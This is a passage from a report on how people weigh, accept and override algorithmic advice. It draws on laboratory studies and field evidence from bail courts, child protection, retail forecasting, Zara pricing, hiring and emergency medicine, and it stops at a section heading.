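Logg's findings are more compatible with Dietvorst's 2015 results than the two papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between a model and themselves, while Logg's mostly received advice from an algorithm or from other people. When Logg's team had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Similarly, Dietvorst's participants seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Logg's participants also hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. When Dietvorst's participants hadn't seen the model perform, most of them chose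 it too.

Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This agrees with the baseball result and is worrying for oversight because organisations usually pick experts as overseers.

A person can also prefer algorithms to people and still underuse them. Logg's participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45, which is low for an average of hundreds of guesses that was off by one pound. They didn't know how accurate the advice was, but they knew it drew on many people's estimates, which should count for more than one person's guess. This report defines algorithm aversion as giving a model less weight than its accuracy warrants, so the participants showed both aversion and appreciation.

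The kind of task explains some of the remaining disagreement. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis in which Jackson Lu and his co-authors examined 163 studies to reconcile the two findings. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision didn't require attention to a person's individual circumstances. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans, by about half a standard deviation on average. Guessing a stranger's weight meets both conditions, but choosing a treatment for one's own illness often doesn't meet the second.

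These findings are about preferences, and preferring a human can be sensible. A patient with an unusual history may be right to want a doctor who will ask about it. Whether people give a model too little weight depends on how accurate it is in the cases they face, and studies of attitudes don't measure that.

### Does understanding a rule make people accept it?

Showing people how a model works might persuade them that it is capable. In *Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019), Michael Yeomans and colleagues tested this with jokes. A recommender system was better than strangers, friends or family members at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. People still preferred human recommenders, partly because they felt they had a better understanding of how a human chooses jokes. Explaining the system more fully made people more willing to use it.

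People's sense that they understand how others make decisions is partly an illusion. In *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge asked people how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin for cancer. The participants then wrote out an explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm, which suggests they had overestimated how well they understood the doctor. Brief explanations of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it. But an explanation that makes people feel they understand an algorithm as well as a doctor doesn't necessarily help them notice when the algorithm misses a cancer.

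Transparency can also make people less likely to follow an algorithm's advice. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (2022), Cedric Lehmann and colleagues gave participants identical advice, but varied how complex the algorithm was and whether people could see how it worked. Seeing how the algorithm worked reduced people's use of its advice when they thought it was too simple for the task. They didn't discount advice from an algorithm that seemed too complex.

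This is a problem because many of the rules with the best record look too simple. A psychiatrist who sees that the Goldberg Rule only adds and subtracts five scores could reasonably suspect that diagnosis requires more. Employees at a fashion company followed a model less when they could see how it worked. But showing people a formula for apartment prices made no clear difference to how much weight they gave it.

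*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of building trust in an AI, explaining its predictions and telling people how each case turned out. In two experiments, about 1,500 participants in total estimated the chance that speed-dating couples would want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their estimate. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either overall or for that couple. Some learned the real outcome after each revision, and some got both a chart and the outcomes.

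Outcome feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had about half that effect or less, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Feedback clearly improved accuracy in one experiment but not in the other. The charts didn't detectably improve it in either.

Among people who got no feedback, 22% of predictions stayed the same after the AI's advice when there was no chart, and 17% when there was one, so the charts seem to have prompted more revisions. The share of predictions that improved rose from 57% to 59%, while the share that got worse rose from 21% to 24%, which means that roughly half of the extra revisions, or slightly more, were harmful. These differences are small and could be partly due to chance, but they show how an explanation can make people more responsive to a model without making them better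 at using it.

Feedback raised trust on balance here, although Dietvorst's participants lost trust after seeing a model's results. People did react in a partly similar way: when they had followed the AI and it had made their estimate worse, they gave it less weight on the next couple of estimates. Trust may have risen anyway because the AI usually helped and people could move towards it a little at a time without handing over the whole decision.

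### When the advice is wrong

Most of these experiments used models that were better than the participants, so following the advice more would usually have improved their accuracy. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used only bad advice. In it, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's work with a recommended grade of 5 out of 10. Some were told the grade came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2.

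A teacher who left the grade unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair grade. With harsh grades, teachers ended up 1.38 points away on average when the grade was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap between the two labels was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the colleague label. With lenient grades, the label made no detectable difference.

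On average, the teachers removed about half of the error even when they thought an AI had made it. But although the checklist made the right grade easy to work out, they still left large errors in place, whether the grade was attributed to an AI or a colleague. They overrelied on the AI only somewhat more than on a colleague.

Why the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the harsh grades alone because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. However, they asked teachers about this only after the grading, and teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the human colleague. The effect seemed stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but the estimates for these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

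Every recommendation in the experiment was wrong, so it measures only whether teachers reject wrong advice. Teachers who rejected everything the AI suggested would have done well, even if they would also have rejected correct grades. The studies where the model is usually right have the opposite weakness, because people do better in them by accepting more of its advice, whether or not they can tell when it is wrong.

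An invented example shows what both kinds of study can miss. A forecaster makes ten predictions with a model's help. In eight ordinary cases, her first estimate is off by 15 points and the model's by 5. In two unusual cases, she has information that the model lacks, so her first estimate is off by 5 points and the model's by 30. For simplicity, suppose she and the model always miss in the same direction.

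| Weight she gives the model | Error in ordinary cases | Error in unusual cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in every case | 12 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| 0.6 in every case | 9 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 0.75 in ordinary cases, 0 in unusual ones | 7.5 | 5 | 7.0 |

Doubling the weight she gives the model lowers her average error slightly but makes her much less accurate in the cases where she was supposed to catch the model's errors. She would do better by following the model completely, which gives an average error of 10. She beats the model only in the last row, where she follows it more closely in ordinary cases and ignores it in unusual ones. Her average weight of advice is 0.6 in both of the last two rows, so a study that reported only that average would not distinguish them.

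## Overrides in courts and child protection

When a judge or social worker overrides a score, somebody can end up staying in jail or an investigator can end up visiting a family. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The judge may set money bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. Many courts now give the judge a simple risk score to help with this decision.

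### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points scale for these decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that more than 40 counties use it. Its nine factors are the defendant's age and eight items about the current charge and the person's record, including earlier convictions and missed court dates. The scale produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of a violent offence.

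Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points. These are the ones for a new arrest:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge already pending | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
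| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

A 21-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one recently missed court date gets 7 points (2 + 3 + 1 + 1), which converts to a score of 5. At 23 he would get 5 points and a score of 4.

According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each local court system draws up its own table in advance to match PSA scores to release conditions, so the same defendant can get a lenient recommendation in one county and a harsh one in another.

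The PSA is transparent because anyone with the tables can check a score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, in case they make mistakes, but requires every report to list the person's result on all nine factors.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge releases someone against the scale's recommendation, researchers can find out whether he came back to court and stayed out of trouble. But if she detains someone the scale recommended releasing, they can't observe what he would have done outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, they can't directly count how many of a judge's overrides were right, which they need to know to tell whether overriding improved accuracy.

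Looking only at released defendants can make a risk scale seem much more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 people have the same low score, and a judge detains 20 of them because of worrying details in their files. Of the 80 she releases, 8 get into trouble, a failure rate of 10%. If 10 of the 20 she detained would also have got into trouble, the true rate for the group is 18%. A researcher who assumed a 10% failure rate for all 100 would overestimate how well the scale would work without the judge, because the people she detained were riskier than those she released.

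### Bail judges compared with a points scale

Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city used its own points scale, which resembles the PSA and also converts points into scores from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest. The judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

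Judges may override a scale because they want to jail more or fewer people than it recommends, or because they disagree with it about who is risky. To isolate the disagreement, the researchers compared each judge with the scale at the judge's own release rate. For example, they would compare a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. If she ranks defendants exactly as the scale does and is only more lenient, her decisions and the policy will lead to the same rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again).

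That comparison requires the misconduct rate for everyone below a given score, including people whom judges detained. The city assigned judges to cases by a near-random rota, so all the judges saw similar defendants, but some released far more of them than others did. For each cut-off on the scale, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant below the cut-off had been released.

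The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the scale at the same release rates. This average includes the 10% of judges who did better than the scale. Nearly 70% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The result about random release is less certain than the finding that most judges did worse than the scale. The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the scale has a standard error of 6 percentage points, compared with 14 points for the random-release figure of nearly 70%. The estimates also imply that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. This would mean that the defendants the judges detained were safer on average, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point,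 so the difference could be due to chance.

The main finding held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second, so a few unlucky months don't explain the finding.

### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the scale about as often as the others did, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. They had about as much experience as the others, though they were less likely to be former police officers.

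The two groups of judges differed in how they used facts that the scale leaves out. Angelova and colleagues built statistical copies of both groups' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists, using only the facts in the scale. The weaker judges did worse than their copies, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges outperformed theirs, so their departures from their usual policy contained useful information.

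The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose files noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. When 28 of the judges answered a survey about setting money bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker ones put more on demographic facts such as race.

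Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, these judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they released the same people as other judges.

### A trial that favoured the judge

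A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. In a random half of these cases, the judge saw the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. In every case, the judge either imposed cash bail or released the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: imposing cash bail on someone who wouldn't have been arrested again on a signature bond, and accepting a signature bond from someone who was arrested again.

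Randomisation makes it possible to measure whether the scores changed the number of people who received cash bail unnecessarily, even though nobody can observe that number. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people. Because people were assigned at random, about the same number in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives bonds to 600 such people in the first half and 580 in the second, she has imposed about 20 more unnecessary cash bails in the second half.

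The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, usually because the judge thought it was too harsh. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not detectably change the rate of mistakes.

The trial had no group of cases that the scale decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even at the favourable end of that range, following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. There was no clear difference in the number of people who were released and then arrested again. Overall, the judge did clearly better if imposing unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.8 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, the result is uncertain, and the scale was not clearly better at any ratio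 the researchers tested.

### How both results can hold

Angelova and colleagues asked whether the scale ranked defendants better than the judges did. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the county's recommendations, with the cut-off the county had chosen, were better than the judge's decisions. A scale can do well on the first question and badly on the second. In this invented example, 250 of 1,000 people would be arrested again if they got signature bonds:

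| | Given cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Missed rearrests | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Scale, same number as the judge | 200 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Scale, at the county's cut-off | 400 | 240 | 90 | 330 |

The scale ranks people better than the judge does, so it makes fewer mistakes when both impose cash bail on 200 people. At the county's harsher cut-off, it makes more mistakes than the judge, because most of the additional people given cash bail would not have been rearrested. Someone who thinks a missed rearrest is twice as bad as an unnecessary cash bail would still prefer the county's cut-off to the judge's decisions.

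A harsh cut-off probably explains part of what happened in Dane County, where the recommendations were usually stricter than the judge's decisions. The researchers also calculated that a judge should follow the scale only for people with fairly high scores and the violence flag. But they didn't compare the judge and the scale at the same rate of cash bail, so it's unclear from the trial which of them ranked defendants better.

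The places also differed in other ways. The mid-Atlantic city had built its scale from local cases and updated it several times, which may have made it more accurate there than a national scale would be in Wisconsin. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn information the scale left out. Even in that city, one judge in ten did better than the scale, so a trial elsewhere could well include such a judge. Different definitions of misconduct probably matter less, because the city's judges also did worse than their scale when misconduct was measured by new arrests, as it was in the Dane County analysis.

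### Judges with other aims

Judges may override some kinds of recommendation more than others, whether or not the scale is less accurate for those cases. From 2011 to 2013, for example, Kentucky used a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points and a risk level of low, moderate or high. Court staff told judges the level over the phone, but not the points. A June 2011 law made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of the cases in Albright's data. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

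Judges often rejected the recommendation. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. Release without money bail increased more sharply, by about 50% in relative terms according to Albright, presumably because many defendants had previously got out by paying bail.

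The calculation of risk didn't change in 2011, and Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. A judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing more about him from the law. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the law recommended release.

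Albright also found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier work that found the same pattern. That work also found that the racial gap grew partly because judges in whiter counties complied more. A recommendation that applied the same standard to everybody could widen the gap because judges chose when to follow it.

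In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using a risk score to decide which people convicted of nonviolent felonies could avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just below and just above the cut-off. Those just below it, whom the score recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it, and overrides varied with the defendant's age.

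Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they had higher scores, but judges were systematically lenient with them. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the score reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to rely on it less over time.

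Judges consider blame as well as the risk of further crime when sentencing, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The leniency towards young defendants is therefore a mistake if the only aim is to predict crime, but the judges may have known that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still have thought that prison was wrong. This defence is much weaker in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law allowed bail judges there to consider only the risk of misconduct.

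Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the Virginia score changed racial disparities statewide, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants who had the same score.

### Faulty scores in child protection

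Workers at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. When the score for removal is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

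The county later found that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries sometimes returned a zero where a family had a record, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

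This is some of the best evidence that officials can catch a model's errors on the job, but the errors were unusual. Workers had heard the call and could look up the same records that the tool had misread, so they could see if it had treated a parent with a criminal record as having none. They would have no such discrepancy to notice if a tool read every record correctly and still predicted badly. The researchers also judged each score against the corrected score, not against what later happened to the child. Most of the scores workers saw were correct or nearly so, so the study provides little evidence of how they would respond to a tool that was often badly wrong.

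Officials may also catch errors more readily in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where staff sometimes miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences.

Allegheny County's workers also seem to have made fairer decisions than the tool would have made alone. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, compared the two. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the comparison showed that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. In Kentucky, overrides had the opposite effect.

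A tool can also reduce disparities in its users' decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child protection workers had access to a risk score for some cases but not others. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores, possibly because the score led workers to see low-risk Black children as similar to other low-risk children. This is compatible with Cheng's result, because the field experiment compared workers with and without a tool, while Cheng compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared Allegheny County before and after it adopted the tool and found no significant change in disparities. A smaller disparity also doesn't necessarily mean that workers investigated the right families.

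### How much openness explains

None of these studies compared officials who were shown how a scale worked with officials who saw only its result, so they can't directly show whether transparency improves overrides. Comparisons between places are weaker evidence, but they don't suggest a large benefit. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city were trained in how the scale worked, and each report listed all the factors it used, but most of them still did worse than the scale. The workers in Allegheny County saw a single number that summarised a large set of records, and they caught some of its faults. They probably did so because they had access to the underlying facts, which they would have needed even if they had known the formula.

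In the city, seeing the scale's factors did not seem to stop judges from counting a fact twice. The judges could see that the scale already gave points for being on probation or parole. Yet among defendants with the same score, both the better and the weaker judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was on probation or parole. The extra weight might have been justified if the scale gave the fact too few points, but when Angelova and colleagues reconstructed how the judges used the scale's own factors, the result was less accurate than the scale, although the difference was small and imprecise.

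Transparency may still have helped in ways these studies couldn't detect, for example by making the judges' overrides less harmful. The Dane County trial could have tested this with a third group of cases, in which the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation but not the nine factors behind them.

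## Overrides in companies and clinics

Employees at a fashion company decided how much stock to send to each shop, sometimes with a model they could understand and sometimes with one they couldn't. This is close to the comparison missing from the Dane County trial. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared how often the employees accepted each model's advice and how good the resulting decisions were.

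### Two models for stocking shops

The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that half the decisions came with recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other half came with recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays. Employees could work out why the first model recommended a number, but not why the second did. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the employees' first judgments.

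When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the complex model's recommendations and made better decisions with it. The two models performed about equally well, but when employees overruled the simple one, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the stocking decisions. From these interviews they developed the idea of overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject a transparent model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it. When a number surprised them, employees looked for the inputs that had produced it, made up a story connecting the two, and used the story as a reason to overrule the model.

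For example, suppose a shop sold 10, 12 and 20 handbags in the last three weeks. The model gives those weeks weights of one, two and three sixths, so it recommends sending about 16. The employee sees that last week's 20 pushed the number up. She decides a coach party must have come through town, and sends 11. She is right about how the model reached 16, but she can't learn from the formula whether the jump in sales was a fluke. If demand has risen, the shop will run out.

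The experiment can't show that visibility alone caused the difference, because the models differed in other ways. The simple model left out promotions and holidays, so an employee who knew about a coming promotion had a good reason to overrule it. Some employees may also have thought that three weeks of sales was too little data to rely on. But if these were the main reasons for the extra overrides, the results should have been better.

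The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model. DeStefano and colleagues think this reassured them, and attribute the higher acceptance to their colleagues' involvement combined with a model whose workings nobody could examine for faults. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi's field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, makes the role of colleagues' involvement plausible. Workers there were generally reluctant to take an algorithm's advice, but followed it more once the algorithm included their own forecasts.

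A cleaner test would give everyone the same model and show the formula to only half of them. The Tapestry study also appears to have remained a working paper, since the first author's Georgetown University faculty page, *Tim DeStefano*, lists only a preprint. The study is still good evidence that a company can't count on a simpler model, even one that is just as accurate, to produce better decisions.

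### When forecasters change a forecast

People can invent reasons to overrule a formula without seeing it. In many companies, software forecasts demand for each product and planners then adjust the figures. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 such forecasts with what happened. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier account of research on four British-based companies, reported that planners found a ready explanation for almost every movement in a sales graph, including random ones.

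Planners at a food manufacturer adjusted 91% of the forecasts. Those at a retailer adjusted only about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to review each week. Many adjustments were tiny, as if the planners wanted to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the early forecasts, then approved the later ones with little scrutiny once they were tired.

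The adjustments helped on average in three of the four companies. Outside the retailer, they reduced the average error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from large changes, while small ones had little effect and sometimes made the forecast worse.

Fildes and Goodwin think this is because making a large change takes courage. A planner who doubles a forecast and turns out to be wrong may have to explain the mistake to senior managers, so she is likely to make such a change only when she has reliable information about something important, such as a promotion that the software doesn't account for. A planner with only a vague feeling makes a small change. The size of a change is therefore a rough sign of how good the reason for it is.

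A tight limit on changes, like the one that made Dietvorst's participants more willing to use a model, would therefore work badly in these companies because it would block the large corrections that help most while still allowing the small ones that achieve nothing.

Downward adjustments improved accuracy much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward ones were in the wrong direction. For example, if the software forecasts sales of 600 and the planner raises this to 650, but the company sells 580, she has made the forecast worse. The researchers suspect that planners were too optimistic, partly because of the influence of colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculated that if the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

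That figure probably overstates the harm from optimism, because percentage errors weigh forecasts that are too high more heavily than those that are too low. A forecast of 100 is 100% too high if sales are 50, but a forecast of 50 is only 50% too low if sales are 100. The count of changes in the wrong direction doesn't have this problem, and it also shows that upward adjustments were worse.

Upward changes to the retailer's forecasts raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which should be higher than expected sales. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 for this reason. Like the Virginia judges who were lenient with young defendants, the planners were partly pursuing a different aim from the one the researchers measured. But they called their figures "forecasts" and had never worked out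 how much extra stock was worth holding, so nobody could tell whether the changes were good.

More recent data are similar. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically reduced bias and error for only just over half of products, though the results varied between datasets. Planners clearly have information that the software lacks, but they lose much of the benefit by changing forecasts when they have nothing to add.

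### Old habits at Zara

People may also override a model because they still follow the rule of thumb it was supposed to replace. At the end of each season, the clothing chain Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks, and each country's manager decides every week which prices to cut. Managers used to cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale, or to merge two price groups so that they had fewer prices to set.

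Zara then introduced a tool that forecasts demand and recommends the prices expected to bring in the most revenue, which sometimes means leaving stock unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and could sell them all at €20 or 80 of them at €30. The higher price earns €2,400 instead of €2,000, even though 20 coats are left over.

In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's pricing tool increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that managers often didn't follow the tool, although Zara had expected them to do so willingly because their pay rose with revenue. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46% in countries where franchisees ran them.

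The managers' overrides looked a lot like the old rule. Across all the price groups, the tool's median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Managers overrode the tool more often, and moved further from its price, when the remaining stock was likely to last longer. When they overrode it, they also tended to use fewer price groups than it recommended.

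Managers with inside information about local demand would sometimes have needed to price above the tool's recommendation and sometimes below it. Those in franchise countries went lower in 38.5% of cases and higher in only 15.1%. Any particular cut may have been right, because some managers may have known that demand was weak, but information about individual products doesn't readily explain why so many cuts followed the old rule. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who overrode the tool more often also earned less revenue, although their markets may have differed in other ways.

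In summer 2011, Zara tried to draw managers' attention to revenue by adding a figure to the tool's screen that showed clearance revenue so far as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no clear effect on how often franchise managers followed the tool. A year later, Zara also displayed the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, so managers could tell whether the current figure was good.

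After the second change, acceptance among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in countries with Zara's own shops. It rose by 15 points among those who had followed the tool least and fell by about 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of that difference is probably regression to the mean, since managers with unusually low or high acceptance in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

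The comparison between the two groups is also imperfect, because Zara changed the screen for everybody at once and managers in the own-shop countries had helped to design the changes. Revenue improved over the same years, but it's hard to say how much the new screen contributed because no group kept the old one.

Both changes at Zara showed managers how well their own decisions were doing, not how the tool calculated its prices, so the result does not directly support transparent models. In the speed-dating experiments, outcome feedback had a larger effect than explanations.

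### Exceptions in hiring

Hiring managers often defend exceptions by saying that they have met the applicant. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li tested this defence in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), using data from 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs such as data entry and call-centre work. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked.

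Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 15% longer, which matters in jobs that people often leave within months. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which suggests that they were not using private information well.

Managers who make many exceptions could have worse jobs to fill, so the researchers also compared green applicants whom a manager had passed over and later hired with the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The green applicants stayed longer, which is hard to explain if the manager had good reasons for the original choice.

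Alternatively, the managers may have chosen people who would leave sooner but work better in the meantime. Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication, reported that Li had found no statistical evidence of this, and that in some cases the exceptions did worse. Because the managers had seen only a colour, we can't tell from this result whether they would have made better exceptions if they had known how the test was scored. It does show that having additional information, here from interviews, isn't enough to make a person's exceptions useful, which was also the problem with the parole interviewers in Pennsylvania.

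### Rules that doctors carry in their heads

Emergency doctors used to send most people with a twisted ankle for an X-ray, although few of them had a fracture. In the early 1990s, Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa developed a short set of rules to cut down on unnecessary X-rays. A patient with pain near the ankle bones needs an ankle X-ray only if at least one of these is true:

- pressing on the back edge or tip of the outer ankle bone hurts
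- pressing on the back edge or tip of the inner ankle bone hurts
- the patient couldn't take four steps just after the injury and still can't in the emergency department

The rules miss very few fractures, but they call for X-rays of many people who don't have one. In a 1994 trial, Stiell's team taught the rules to doctors at one hospital and used another for comparison. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital where doctors learned the rules and rose by 2% at the other. A larger trial in 1995 covered 12,777 patients at eight Canadian hospitals and compared the year before doctors learned the rules with the year after. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 83% to 61%, with a drop at every hospital. Doctors were no more likely than before to send people home with a fracture that was discovered later.

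This is strong evidence that simple rules can improve experts' decisions, and their simplicity was important. A doctor can learn the rules in minutes and apply them with her hands while she examines the patient. Simplicity also helps her see when not to use them. Because the rules depend on the patient feeling pain, they may fail for someone who is drunk or has nerve damage in the feet. A doctor would find it much harder to make this useful kind of override if a computer displayed only "no X-ray needed". The trials didn't measure how many fractures doctors caught this way.

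Knowing the rules wasn't always enough to change what doctors did. Cameron and Naylor reported in 1999 that a programme to spread the rules among Ontario hospitals had no effect on the use of X-rays. Stiell's trials involved a concerted effort at each hospital, which probably explains part of their success.

In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (1997), Lee Green and David Mehr studied doctors at a Michigan hospital who were sending most patients with a suspected heart attack to the coronary care unit, including many who didn't need it. Green and Mehr gave the doctors a chart that turned a few facts, such as whether the patient had chest pain and what the heart tracing showed, into a probability of serious heart trouble.

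Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies simple decision rules, recounts in *Gut Feelings* (2007) that the doctors' decisions improved and stayed better after the researchers took the chart away. The doctors could hardly have memorised dozens of probabilities. Gigerenzer thinks they had learned which facts to look at. That would fit older research on judgment, in which experts were better at picking out relevant facts than at weighing them.

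The doctors' decisions could also have stayed better after the chart was gone because something else at the hospital had changed their habits. Without a comparison hospital, it's difficult to tell whether that or the chart caused the lasting improvement. Green and Mehr went on to propose an even simpler rule, in which doctors answer at most three questions. The first is whether the heart tracing shows a shift in what cardiologists call the ST segment. If it does, the patient goes straight to coronary care, whatever the other two answers would have been.

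### A guideline that doctors depart from

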